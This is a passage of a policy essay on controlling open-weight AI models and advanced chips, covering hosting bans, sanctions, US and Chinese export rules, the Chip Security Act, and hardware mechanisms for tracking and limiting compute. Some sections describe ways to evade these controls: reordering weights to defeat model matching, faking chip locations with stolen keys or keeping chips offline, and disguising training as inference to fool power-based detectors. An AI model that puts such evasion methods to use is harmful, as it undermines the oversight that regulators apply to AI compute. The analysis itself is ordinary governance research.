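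A ban on hosting would also be harder to apply than it sounds. The simplest way for a host to recognise a banned file is to compute its hash, a short code that depends on the file's entire contents, and compare it with a list of banned files' hashes. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and fine-tuning and compression change nearly all the weights, so modified copies would not match the list.

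The host could instead compare the models' weights. Lightly fine-tuned copies usually stay numerically close to the original, so this would catch many of them. But someone who wants to hide a copy's origin can reorder the network's internal units and change their connections to match. The model will behave exactly as before, but its weights will no longer line up with the original's. The host would then need tests that still work after reordering, and would have to run them on hundreds of thousands of models.

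A government would also have to decide how many of a banned model's derivatives to remove. Alibaba's Qwen models are the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. If the government banned one popular version of Qwen, it would either remove thousands of harmless derivatives or leave up a few that still had the dangerous ability.

Several cloud companies offer a catalogue of ready-to-use models, and they can easily remove a banned one. But they also rent out machines on which customers install whatever they like, so even after removing a model from its catalogue, a provider could unknowingly run it for a customer who had copied the files over. To find out, the provider would have to search customers' disks or memory, which hospitals and banks would resist for good reasons.

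Still, the largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, so a ban covering both hosts and clouds would make them very inconvenient to run inside the United States. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and data centres would remain a problem, and proposes cooperating with other governments, above all China's. The United States and China already work together against child-abuse networks and cyber-scam centres. An article on the legal site Just Security opposes export controls on open-source models, arguing that they would be porous and would damage American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release, which puts the decision back with the developer.

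### Business users and people who download a model

Companies that build products on open-weight models are easy to regulate because they have lawyers, auditors and customers who ask questions. Most would drop a banned model within weeks. But, as Amodei argued, they are unlikely to be the attackers, so a rule that applies only to them would achieve little.

Such a rule could also cause problems abroad. The National Law Review article mentions K2 Think, a Qwen-based reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore's SEA-LION, which moved to a Qwen base. An American ban on every descendant of a Chinese model would cover the national AI projects of friendly governments.

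American companies can already break export law through the way they use Chinese models. An engineer who pastes a controlled design into a chatbot on a server in China has exported the design. Running downloaded weights on the company's own computer is safer in this respect, because the design isn't sent anywhere.

A government could also try to stop individuals from downloading weights. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have prohibited the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with penalties taken from export-control law, where a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Downloading a Chinese model to a laptop is arguably importing Chinese technology, in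 which case a student who wilfully broke the ban by downloading DeepSeek at home could have faced those penalties.

Prosecutors would have pursued few students. They could have identified some, because an American host keeps records of downloads and people on file-sharing networks expose their internet addresses to each other. But millions of people had the files, and a severe penalty that authorities almost never apply mainly deters conscientious people, so university laboratories would have stopped testing Chinese models for hidden flaws long before criminals stopped using them.

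The United States handled Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, more sensibly. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the company from selling its software to Americans or updating it, but said people who kept using it would face no penalty. Most users had to switch anyway, since antivirus software is little use without updates. Model weights keep working without updates, so the same approach would remove a Chinese developer's paid services from the American market but leave its downloaded models running.

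### Sanctions on the developer

Officials who want to retaliate for the alleged distillation of American models could also act against the accused developers, for example by adding them to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS threatened to list foreign companies that train models for Chinese firms if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

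The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so it doesn't stop them from downloading that company's weights. BIS added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. The company still published GLM-5.2 seventeen months later, and Hugging Face was free to use the model.

The Treasury's financial sanctions go further, since they forbid Americans almost any dealings with the target. But the main law behind them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not let the president restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether a court would apply it to model weights.

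Sanctions would hurt a developer that wants foreign investors and paying customers, but they could also make it more willing to release its weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve their users and train the next model at the same time, which is one reason to let others run their models. A company that can no longer sell abroad loses even less by giving its weights away.

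### China's draft export controls

China's government is best placed to stop the release of the strongest open-weight models. Webster wrote in August 2026 that it could certainly prevent Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Since it had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster inferred that it had not seen them as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for "open source and openness", but also for security and controllability. Webster concluded that the leadership had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

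He doubted that political dissent would change the government's mind. People in China have to prove their identity to get online and to use the large platforms, and running the strongest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a dissident with a private model would have trouble reaching anyone. He thought a threat to China's own interests from AI-assisted cyberattacks was more likely to change it.

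Two months later the Ministry of Commerce published its draft ban on exporting AI attack tools. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is using the draft to show the world that it can shut off the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so for now. Start-ups and research institutions in many countries have come to depend on these models.

In November the ban was still a proposal, but Tencent and Moonshot had already weakened the cyber abilities of their new models. A Chinese developer can guess what the ministry wants before the text is final, and it has no realistic chance of beating the ministry in court.

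If the draft becomes law, it could affect future releases much more than any American rule on hosts, because it would apply before the weights leave the developer. It can't recall weights that have already been released, such as those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It would also serve Chinese interests, which only partly overlap with those of other countries. A ministry with the power to block dangerous models could also block a harmless one during a trade dispute, or allow a dangerous one to go to friendly countries.

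### Are weights speech?

If the US government tried to do the same, it would have to deal with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to release weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his own encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Two of the three judges held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion. They stressed that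 they were not calling all software expressive. The full court then withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no final ruling came.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export the relevant chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, but not in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. It added that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard.

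The argument for treating weights the same way is that researchers learn from them and communicate by sharing them. A scientist who studies how a network represents deception needs the weights, much as a cryptographer needs the code. Developers also make training choices that shape the style of a model's responses and the values they reflect, and publishing the weights passes those choices on.

The argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody wrote them and nobody can read them. Bernstein could have explained every line of his program, but no engineer can explain a trillion numbers produced by an automated process. Weights look more like compiled machine code than like an essay. A model's answers may well be speech, but that doesn't make its weights speech. This seems the better argument for most uses of a model, though a court that wanted to protect research could easily find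 enough expression in the weights to apply the *Junger* standard.

A Chinese company in Beijing can't claim First Amendment rights, but an American who wants to download its model might be able to. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened their right to receive it. A penalty for downloading a model would raise a more direct First Amendment problem of this kind than a duty on its developer would.

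Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech. Vagle proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections from the start. The system might then survive if courts later decide that weights are speech, and developers would have had a fair procedure even if courts decide otherwise.

The US Supreme Court set out the standard American version of such protections in 1965, for film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, and to uphold a ban it must go to court and bear the burden of proof. The court must then rule promptly. The judges in *Bernstein* found that the encryption rules fell short of these requirements.

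Applied to weights, they would give officials a short, fixed period to test a model before release. To block the release, officials would have to show a judge what the model could do, in closed session if the evidence were dangerous. The June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, gave no details of the danger, set no deadline for a decision, and left a customer to start the lawsuit. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

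Quick decisions reduce safety. A worst-case test that takes weeks doesn't fit easily into a deadline designed for reviewing films. A judge with no technical training would also have to weigh an expert's forecast of how strangers would misuse the model, and might allow its release because nobody could prove the harm in advance. That mistake would be permanent, because a higher court can't reverse a release. If officials wrongly block a harmless model, the developer can still publish it a few months later, though it may have lost much of its commercial value by then.

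## Can chip makers be made to track where their chips go?

A government can in principle keep count of chips long after they are sold, because chips, unlike a model's weights, can't be copied.

Chip makers are also easier to regulate than model developers. There are few of them, and the best known, Nvidia and AMD, are American companies that already need a licence to send their best chips to China and some other countries. BIS can therefore refuse a shipment or set conditions for it, but it has no similar power over a developer who publishes weights.

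A licence mainly controls the first sale. The buyer may resell the chip, or rent it to someone who couldn't have bought it. A new rule also comes too late for chips that customers already have, and it doesn't bind Chinese companies that make their own.

### The gaming card that crossed the line

Before BIS can control advanced chips, it has to define them. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

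TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. AI chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the score is about the same for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

A company could get round a limit on TPP by replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

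In October 2023, BIS put a chip in its most restricted group if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test didn't apply to chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centres, so a gaming card fell into this group only if its TPP was at least 4,800.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost $1,599 at its launch in 2022, can do about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 660.6 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285. Dividing that by the chip's area, about 609 square millimetres, gives a performance density of 8.7. The A100, an older Nvidia chip built for data centres, has a TPP of 4,992, so any TPP limit low enough to cover the A100 would also cover the RTX 4090.

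BIS's first version of the rule, in 2022, avoided this problem because it covered only chips that also had a very fast data connection to other chips, which gaming cards lack. Nvidia responded by selling China data-centre chips with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test to stop this, which brought the RTX 4090 under the rule.

TPP doesn't measure memory either. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 24 gigabytes, while the A100 has up to 80. With so little memory and no fast connection to other cards, the 4090 is much less useful for training a large model than you would expect from its TPP.

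BIS tried to limit the effect on gamers by letting exporters notify it about gaming cards instead of applying for an ordinary licence. Nvidia still released a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has about 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of roughly 4,700. Technology sites reported that Chinese workshops were refitting ordinary RTX 4090s to pack them into AI servers, so BIS had some reason to worry about gaming cards, even if most buyers only wanted to play games.

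### How restricted chips reach China

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists a good deal of evidence that AI chips have been diverted, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold Nvidia's H100, a restricted data-centre chip. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months.

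At $30,000 a chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers usually have a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia import the chips legally, relabel them and ship them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, and others contain 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

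American prosecutors have described similar routes. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. An indictment from November 2025 alleged shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. These are accusations, and they cover only the smugglers investigators found, so nobody can work out the total amount of smuggling from them.

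A large customer can be as hard to police as a shell company. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought many Nvidia chips and faced allegations that it helped supply restricted ones to China. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List in November 2026.

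Restricted chips can reach China legally as well as through smuggling, because BIS can license their sale. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped sending H200s to China. But these approvals cover about 88 times as many chips as the largest shipments Grunewald describes. No tracking system would have flagged the chips, because they would have been where their licences allowed.

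China also makes its own AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but Huawei has since had well over a year to expand. It has no reason to build in a function that reports to American officials. A separate bill, the Match Act, would press US allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of the machines China needs to make these chips. Its supporters think this would slow Chinese production, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026).

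### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling easier to detect. Under its main requirement, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, the Commerce Department would have had 180 days after the bill became law to require a way of verifying a covered chip's location before anyone exported it.

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined "covered" products too broadly. It defined them by their export categories, and the main one was 3A090, the category with the 4,800 limit. It made no exception for chips sold for other purposes. Read literally, the bill would have applied to an RTX 4090 shipped to a gamer in Canada or France.

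Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the sponsors, narrowed the text twice. His August 2025 draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, covered only chips marketed for AI data centres. It was unfinished and still contained a drafter's question about the records that companies would have to keep. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga proposed adding a new version to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

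| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for Commerce to act | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Chips covered | All in the listed export categories | Only those marketed for AI data centres | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| What exported chips would need | Location verification | Location verification, which could include audits or certificates | Some reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
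| Chips inside the United States | Covered only on export | Covered only on export | Expressly excluded |

The June amendment lists things that it does not direct the Commerce Department to do. These include requiring a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely; geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area; and location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because the amendment leaves the department's other export-control powers intact.

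The exclusion for gaming cards depends partly on how a company markets them. The exclusion protects people who play games at home, but it leaves a gap if smugglers buy gaming cards for servers, as the Chinese workshops did. The department could update the list of covered products, but only to keep it limited to data-centre products.

The duties would apply mainly to chip designers and exporters. Companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as Taiwan's TSMC, would have none, though the department could ask anyone in the supply chain where a chip was and who was using it.

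The department would also have a lot of control over how strict the rule was. It would spend up to 210 days studying which methods work and what they cost, and the final requirement would only have to follow the department's own recommendations. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily, conflicted with national security and other export powers could not fix these problems. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures to justify the decision.

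The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The bill apparently left out Huizenga's amendment, since *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House version had no comparable provisions. By 11 November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

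On Thursday 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include the act in the final defence package, after the leaders of both chambers had. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland that the act had undergone "minimal changes". Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the act had a good chance of becoming law. But as of 4 December, both chambers still had to vote, and Congress had not published the text, so outsiders could not check whether the exclusion for gaming cards had survived.

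### Timing a chip's reply

One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a message, or "ping", from a server at a known place. Grunewald, who described the method to Transformer, calls this a landmark server. The method relies on modern data-centre chips being able to prove their identity.

The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature. The signature shows which chip replied, and because nobody could have predicted the number, it also shows that the reply is new. This kind of signed statement is called remote attestation.

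The server then looks at how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If the whole exchange takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t.

A reply after 1 millisecond therefore means that the chip is at most about 100 kilometres from the server. Suppose the chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in nearby Singapore. A chip in Johor could easily reply within 1 millisecond. If it were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable.

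Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as signals in fibre, so a smuggler with a chain of radio towers could send replies faster. A 1-millisecond reply could then come from up to 150 kilometres away, and the quickest reply from Shenzhen would take about 17 milliseconds.

#### Delay and false alarms

A location check that times a chip's replies can't be beaten by routing them through another machine, the usual way to hide a computer's location from a website. If a chip in Shenzhen sends its replies through a machine in Johor, they still have to travel from Shenzhen, and the detour can only add delay, which can't make the chip seem nearer than it is.

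The method is therefore much better at clearing honest customers than at catching smugglers. Cables don't run straight and network equipment delays messages, so a 6-millisecond reply from a chip in Johor shows only that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. That is enough to rule out China. In northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border, the same reply time could come from either country, so ruling out China would require a server close to the chip and a fast connection.

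A server can reduce the uncertainty by sending many pings and keeping the fastest reply, since one quick reply proves that the chip is near. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

The chip also takes time to sign its reply, but it is safer for the server to treat the whole delay as travel time. If the server subtracted the usual signing time to get a tighter estimate, anyone who found a way to sign a millisecond faster could be 100 kilometres farther away than the result suggested.

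#### Stolen keys and silent chips

A smuggler would need the chip's secret key to fake its location. A cheap computer in Johor could then use the key to answer every ping while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Extracting keys one chip at a time may be slow and expensive, but a flaw in the chips' software could expose thousands of keys at once. A smuggler might also try to take over the landmark server or tamper with its clock.

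The easiest way to evade tracking is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The server then gets no reply, which could mean that the chip is in China, that it is broken, or that its owner keeps the whole data centre offline for security. Huizenga's June amendment would give companies a reasonable time to check or repair a chip before any reporting duty applied.

If Commerce didn't require a kill switch, a chip that stopped responding to location checks would keep working. Officials would only learn from the missing response which buyer to question. That would do little to deter shell companies that disappear after one delivery, but Megaspeed was a regular customer that wanted more chips, and Nvidia or BIS could have cut off its supply.

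How often the chips report also matters a great deal, because a single check on delivery can't show where a chip goes the following week. If a buyer is due to receive 10,000 chips in batches of 500 and each batch must report daily, the seller can notice that the first batch has stopped reporting before sending the rest.

### Inspectors and inventories

The June amendment would let the Commerce Department choose methods other than pings. One is for auditors to visit the data centre and check a random sample of the chips. If 5% of a data centre's 10,000 chips are missing and an auditor picks 60 serial numbers at random, the chance that all 60 chips are there is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

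This works only if the auditor chooses the serial numbers and the operator can't prepare for the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 bill called for "periodic" audits, which need not be surprise visits. The June amendment uses the same word. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that an operator with advance notice could move incriminating equipment. It could also borrow chips from another site or fill the racks with lookalikes. The auditor should therefore also have the chips sign a message, because a label with the right serial number is easy to print.

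Another option is an attested inventory, in which the data centre's operator regularly certifies that it still has all its chips. The June amendment would allow this for companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and others that the Commerce Department considers reliable. An American company would have to show that it controlled the chips continuously, including their operation, repair and disposal. This would suit a company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which runs its own data centres abroad and would risk a great deal by lying.

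An inventory is cheap and reveals little about the customers' work, but it depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Inspections are more independent, but BIS has few people to do them. Pings need few staff and can run every day, but they can't reach a data centre that stays offline. The sensible policy would use inventories for trusted American operators, pings for most others, and inspections for chips that don't respond. The amendment would allow this mixture, but it would also let the department choose one weak method for everyone.

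### What Nvidia can already do

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

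Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account. But he had been making a similar claim since 2025, when he told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* adds that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft.

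The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says working prototypes of location checks exist on H100 chips and Nvidia has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations want proof that the technology works on a global scale before it is required. The fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can prove the technology works on that scale without deploying it.

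The two sides are partly arguing about different cases. A chip maker can find out which country a chip is in if the customer cooperates, but nobody has shown publicly that the same method works on thousands of chips whose owner is trying to defeat it. The association has a fair point about the second case, but the method should be tested on a few large shipments now rather than delayed until it is perfect, because even an imperfect check would make smuggling more expensive.

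Nvidia already had a product for the easier case, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips. It announced the product in December 2025 and released it generally in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program can read data about the chips but can't change anything, and it sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It works with Nvidia's three latest generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also use attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

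On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public hearing in the Senate, Nvidia began requiring some customers to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these customers are neoclouds, overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer.

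The announcement makes it hard to argue that all tracking is infeasible, but Nvidia left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the system. It did not say when the system would start or how the audits would verify a chip's location. It also did not disclose any penalty for customers who fail to comply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips, which might be a sufficient penalty for a growing cloud provider.

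The customer controls the server, so the location data would be easy to fake if the program passed along the server's data unchecked. A timed and signed reply to an outside landmark would be much harder to fake. Without one, Fleet Intelligence is more like an attested inventory than an independent check of where the chips are.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May. The tool probably doesn't cover chips smuggled before November, since smugglers have no reason to install it. The Chip Security Act would not do much about those chips either. In the June version, the tracking requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not apply to a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre and stays there.

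### Location and use

Knowing where a chip is does not show what the chip is computing or for whom. A company in Beijing can rent a chip in Johor and train a model on it without the chip crossing a border.

Location tracking can therefore help enforce rules about who may own chips in which country, but not rules about which models people may run. If someone in Ohio removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uses it to write ransomware, the chip is still in a permitted place, and the June amendment would not apply to it.

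Tracking could still affect open-weight models indirectly. If smuggling became harder, Chinese developers would have fewer chips for training, and their next models might come later or be weaker. But this would also worsen the chip shortage that Webster described, which could give those developers more reason to publish their weights.

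## Could a chip refuse to run a dangerous model?

To make a chip refuse a dangerous model, designers would have to add something that can tell a forbidden model or use from everything else the chip does. Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for functions that report on a chip's work or limit it. Some proposals reuse parts already in Nvidia's chips, and the most ambitious proposal would seal a second processor in with the first to check everything that goes in and out.

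### What reaches the chip

A graphics processor receives instructions and numbers, which don't show what the output will be used for. But an observer can measure how much work the chip does and how that work varies over time. Nvidia's H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and the data it sends to other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms.

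Training repeats a recognisable cycle in which the chip runs some examples forward through the model, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Inference has only the forward part. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could tell the two apart from electricity use alone. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings while it trained and ran 17 open-weight models and did 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

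The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time until they added a rule that checked for the weight update. The fourth disguise used a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of weights and is also commonly used to remove a model's refusals.

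The experiment used a single chip, and an auditor would need access to the building to install the sensor and make sure no one tampers with it. Even a perfect detector would classify a hospital's fine-tuning and a terrorist's the same way.

### Recognising one file

Software can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned model by its hash before loading it, just as a host can. But many people change a model's weights for ordinary reasons, which also changes the hash.

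The most common reason a model's hash changes is compression. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Compression software replaces each weight with a whole number of steps. If the step is 0.05, a weight of 0.3127 becomes 6, which stands for 0.30. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but its file is almost entirely different, so the original's hash can't identify it. Each of the many ways to choose the steps produces a different file.

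A chip may not receive the whole file. If eight chips share a model, each holds a part of it, and the software decides where to divide it. The chip could look for weights merely similar to a banned model's, but people can evade this check, as they can on a host, by rearranging the network without changing its behaviour.

A list of banned files would not stop an altered copy of a banned model, because the altered file would no longer match the list. A list of permitted files would block the altered copy, but it would also block every harmless model that someone has altered or made at home.

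### Licences that run out

Another approach is to limit how much work a chip can do without fresh permission. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a system with a digital licence, a meter and a brake:

1. An authority writes a licence for one chip and a fixed amount of work, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. The licence also carries the chip's identity and a serial number, so the owner can't use it on another chip or use it twice.
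3. The meter counts operations, clock cycles or some other measure of work.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner gets a new licence.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a licence for 10²¹ operations would last nearly 12 days at full speed.

The licence has to expire because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that an owner could block a "stop" signal. An owner who needs a new licence gains nothing by blocking messages.

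This works for both training and inference, but the meter counts operations regardless of their purpose. With 10²¹ operations, someone could make five attempts to restore missing biology knowledge to a model with 100 billion weights, using as much text each time as O'Brien and colleagues did. They could instead use an unaltered model of that size to write about five billion tokens. The authority could refuse to renew a known criminal's licence, but it would have to identify the criminal by some means other than the meter.

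A chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. In one proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated milder slowdowns on an Nvidia A100. Cutting a store of fast memory to an eighth of its size slowed the model's reading of a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected its writing of the answer. Making the same memory respond more slowly affected mainly the writing. These mechanisms need very little extra circuitry, but Ma and Forzani leave open who would apply them and when.

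At a fifth of the normal speed, an answer that took one minute takes five. The delay might give defenders time to deal with an attack that depends on thousands of fast attempts, but it would hardly hinder someone who wanted one set of laboratory instructions.

Parts of this technology already exist. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, and Nvidia has sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. A stronger design would spread up to 10,000 locks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attack.

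### Limits on the links between chips

The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so a designer could restrict the connections between chips without slowing the chips themselves. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to anything outside it. In the second, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and accepts only a certain number, which a regulator can raise or lower.

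BIS has asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte per second on communication outside a group of chips. Suppose two groups are training a model with 100 billion weights and must exchange an update for every weight after each step. At 16 bits per weight, each exchange is 200 gigabytes and would take 200 seconds at that limit. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about 230 days.

But newer training methods exchange results much less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose chips synchronised once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a 200-second wait at each synchronisation would lengthen training by less than a tenth. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents. Nobody knows whether these methods can train models that keep up with the best ones, but a link limit that looks strict today may soon have little effect.

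Limiting the links between chips can hinder the training of the next leading model, but it would barely affect the use of published ones. A single card doesn't need links, and a group of eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. A limit loose enough to be useful to an ordinary business would therefore let that business, or a criminal with the same equipment, run almost any open-weight model.

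### Proof of what a chip has run

A chip can use remote attestation to prove which software it is running, as well as proving its identity in a location check. The H100 contains keys that Nvidia adds during manufacture, and it checks that its firmware is genuine when it starts. A more advanced chip could sign a statement that it had loaded a particular model with a particular content filter.

Petrie and colleagues would use signed "receipts" to extend this to training. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 5 × 10²⁰ operations to a model, their receipts add up to 10²¹. A final receipt could show only that the total was below 10²², which keeps the exact figure private. A data centre could also use receipts to show that it had not trained a large model in secret. If it could do 10²⁵ operations in a month, and its receipts showed that 99% of that capacity was idle or used for permitted work, at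 most 10²³ operations would be unaccounted for.

That would rule out secretly training a leading model from scratch in that month, but it would still leave enough compute for more than 500 attempts at the biology fine-tuning above.

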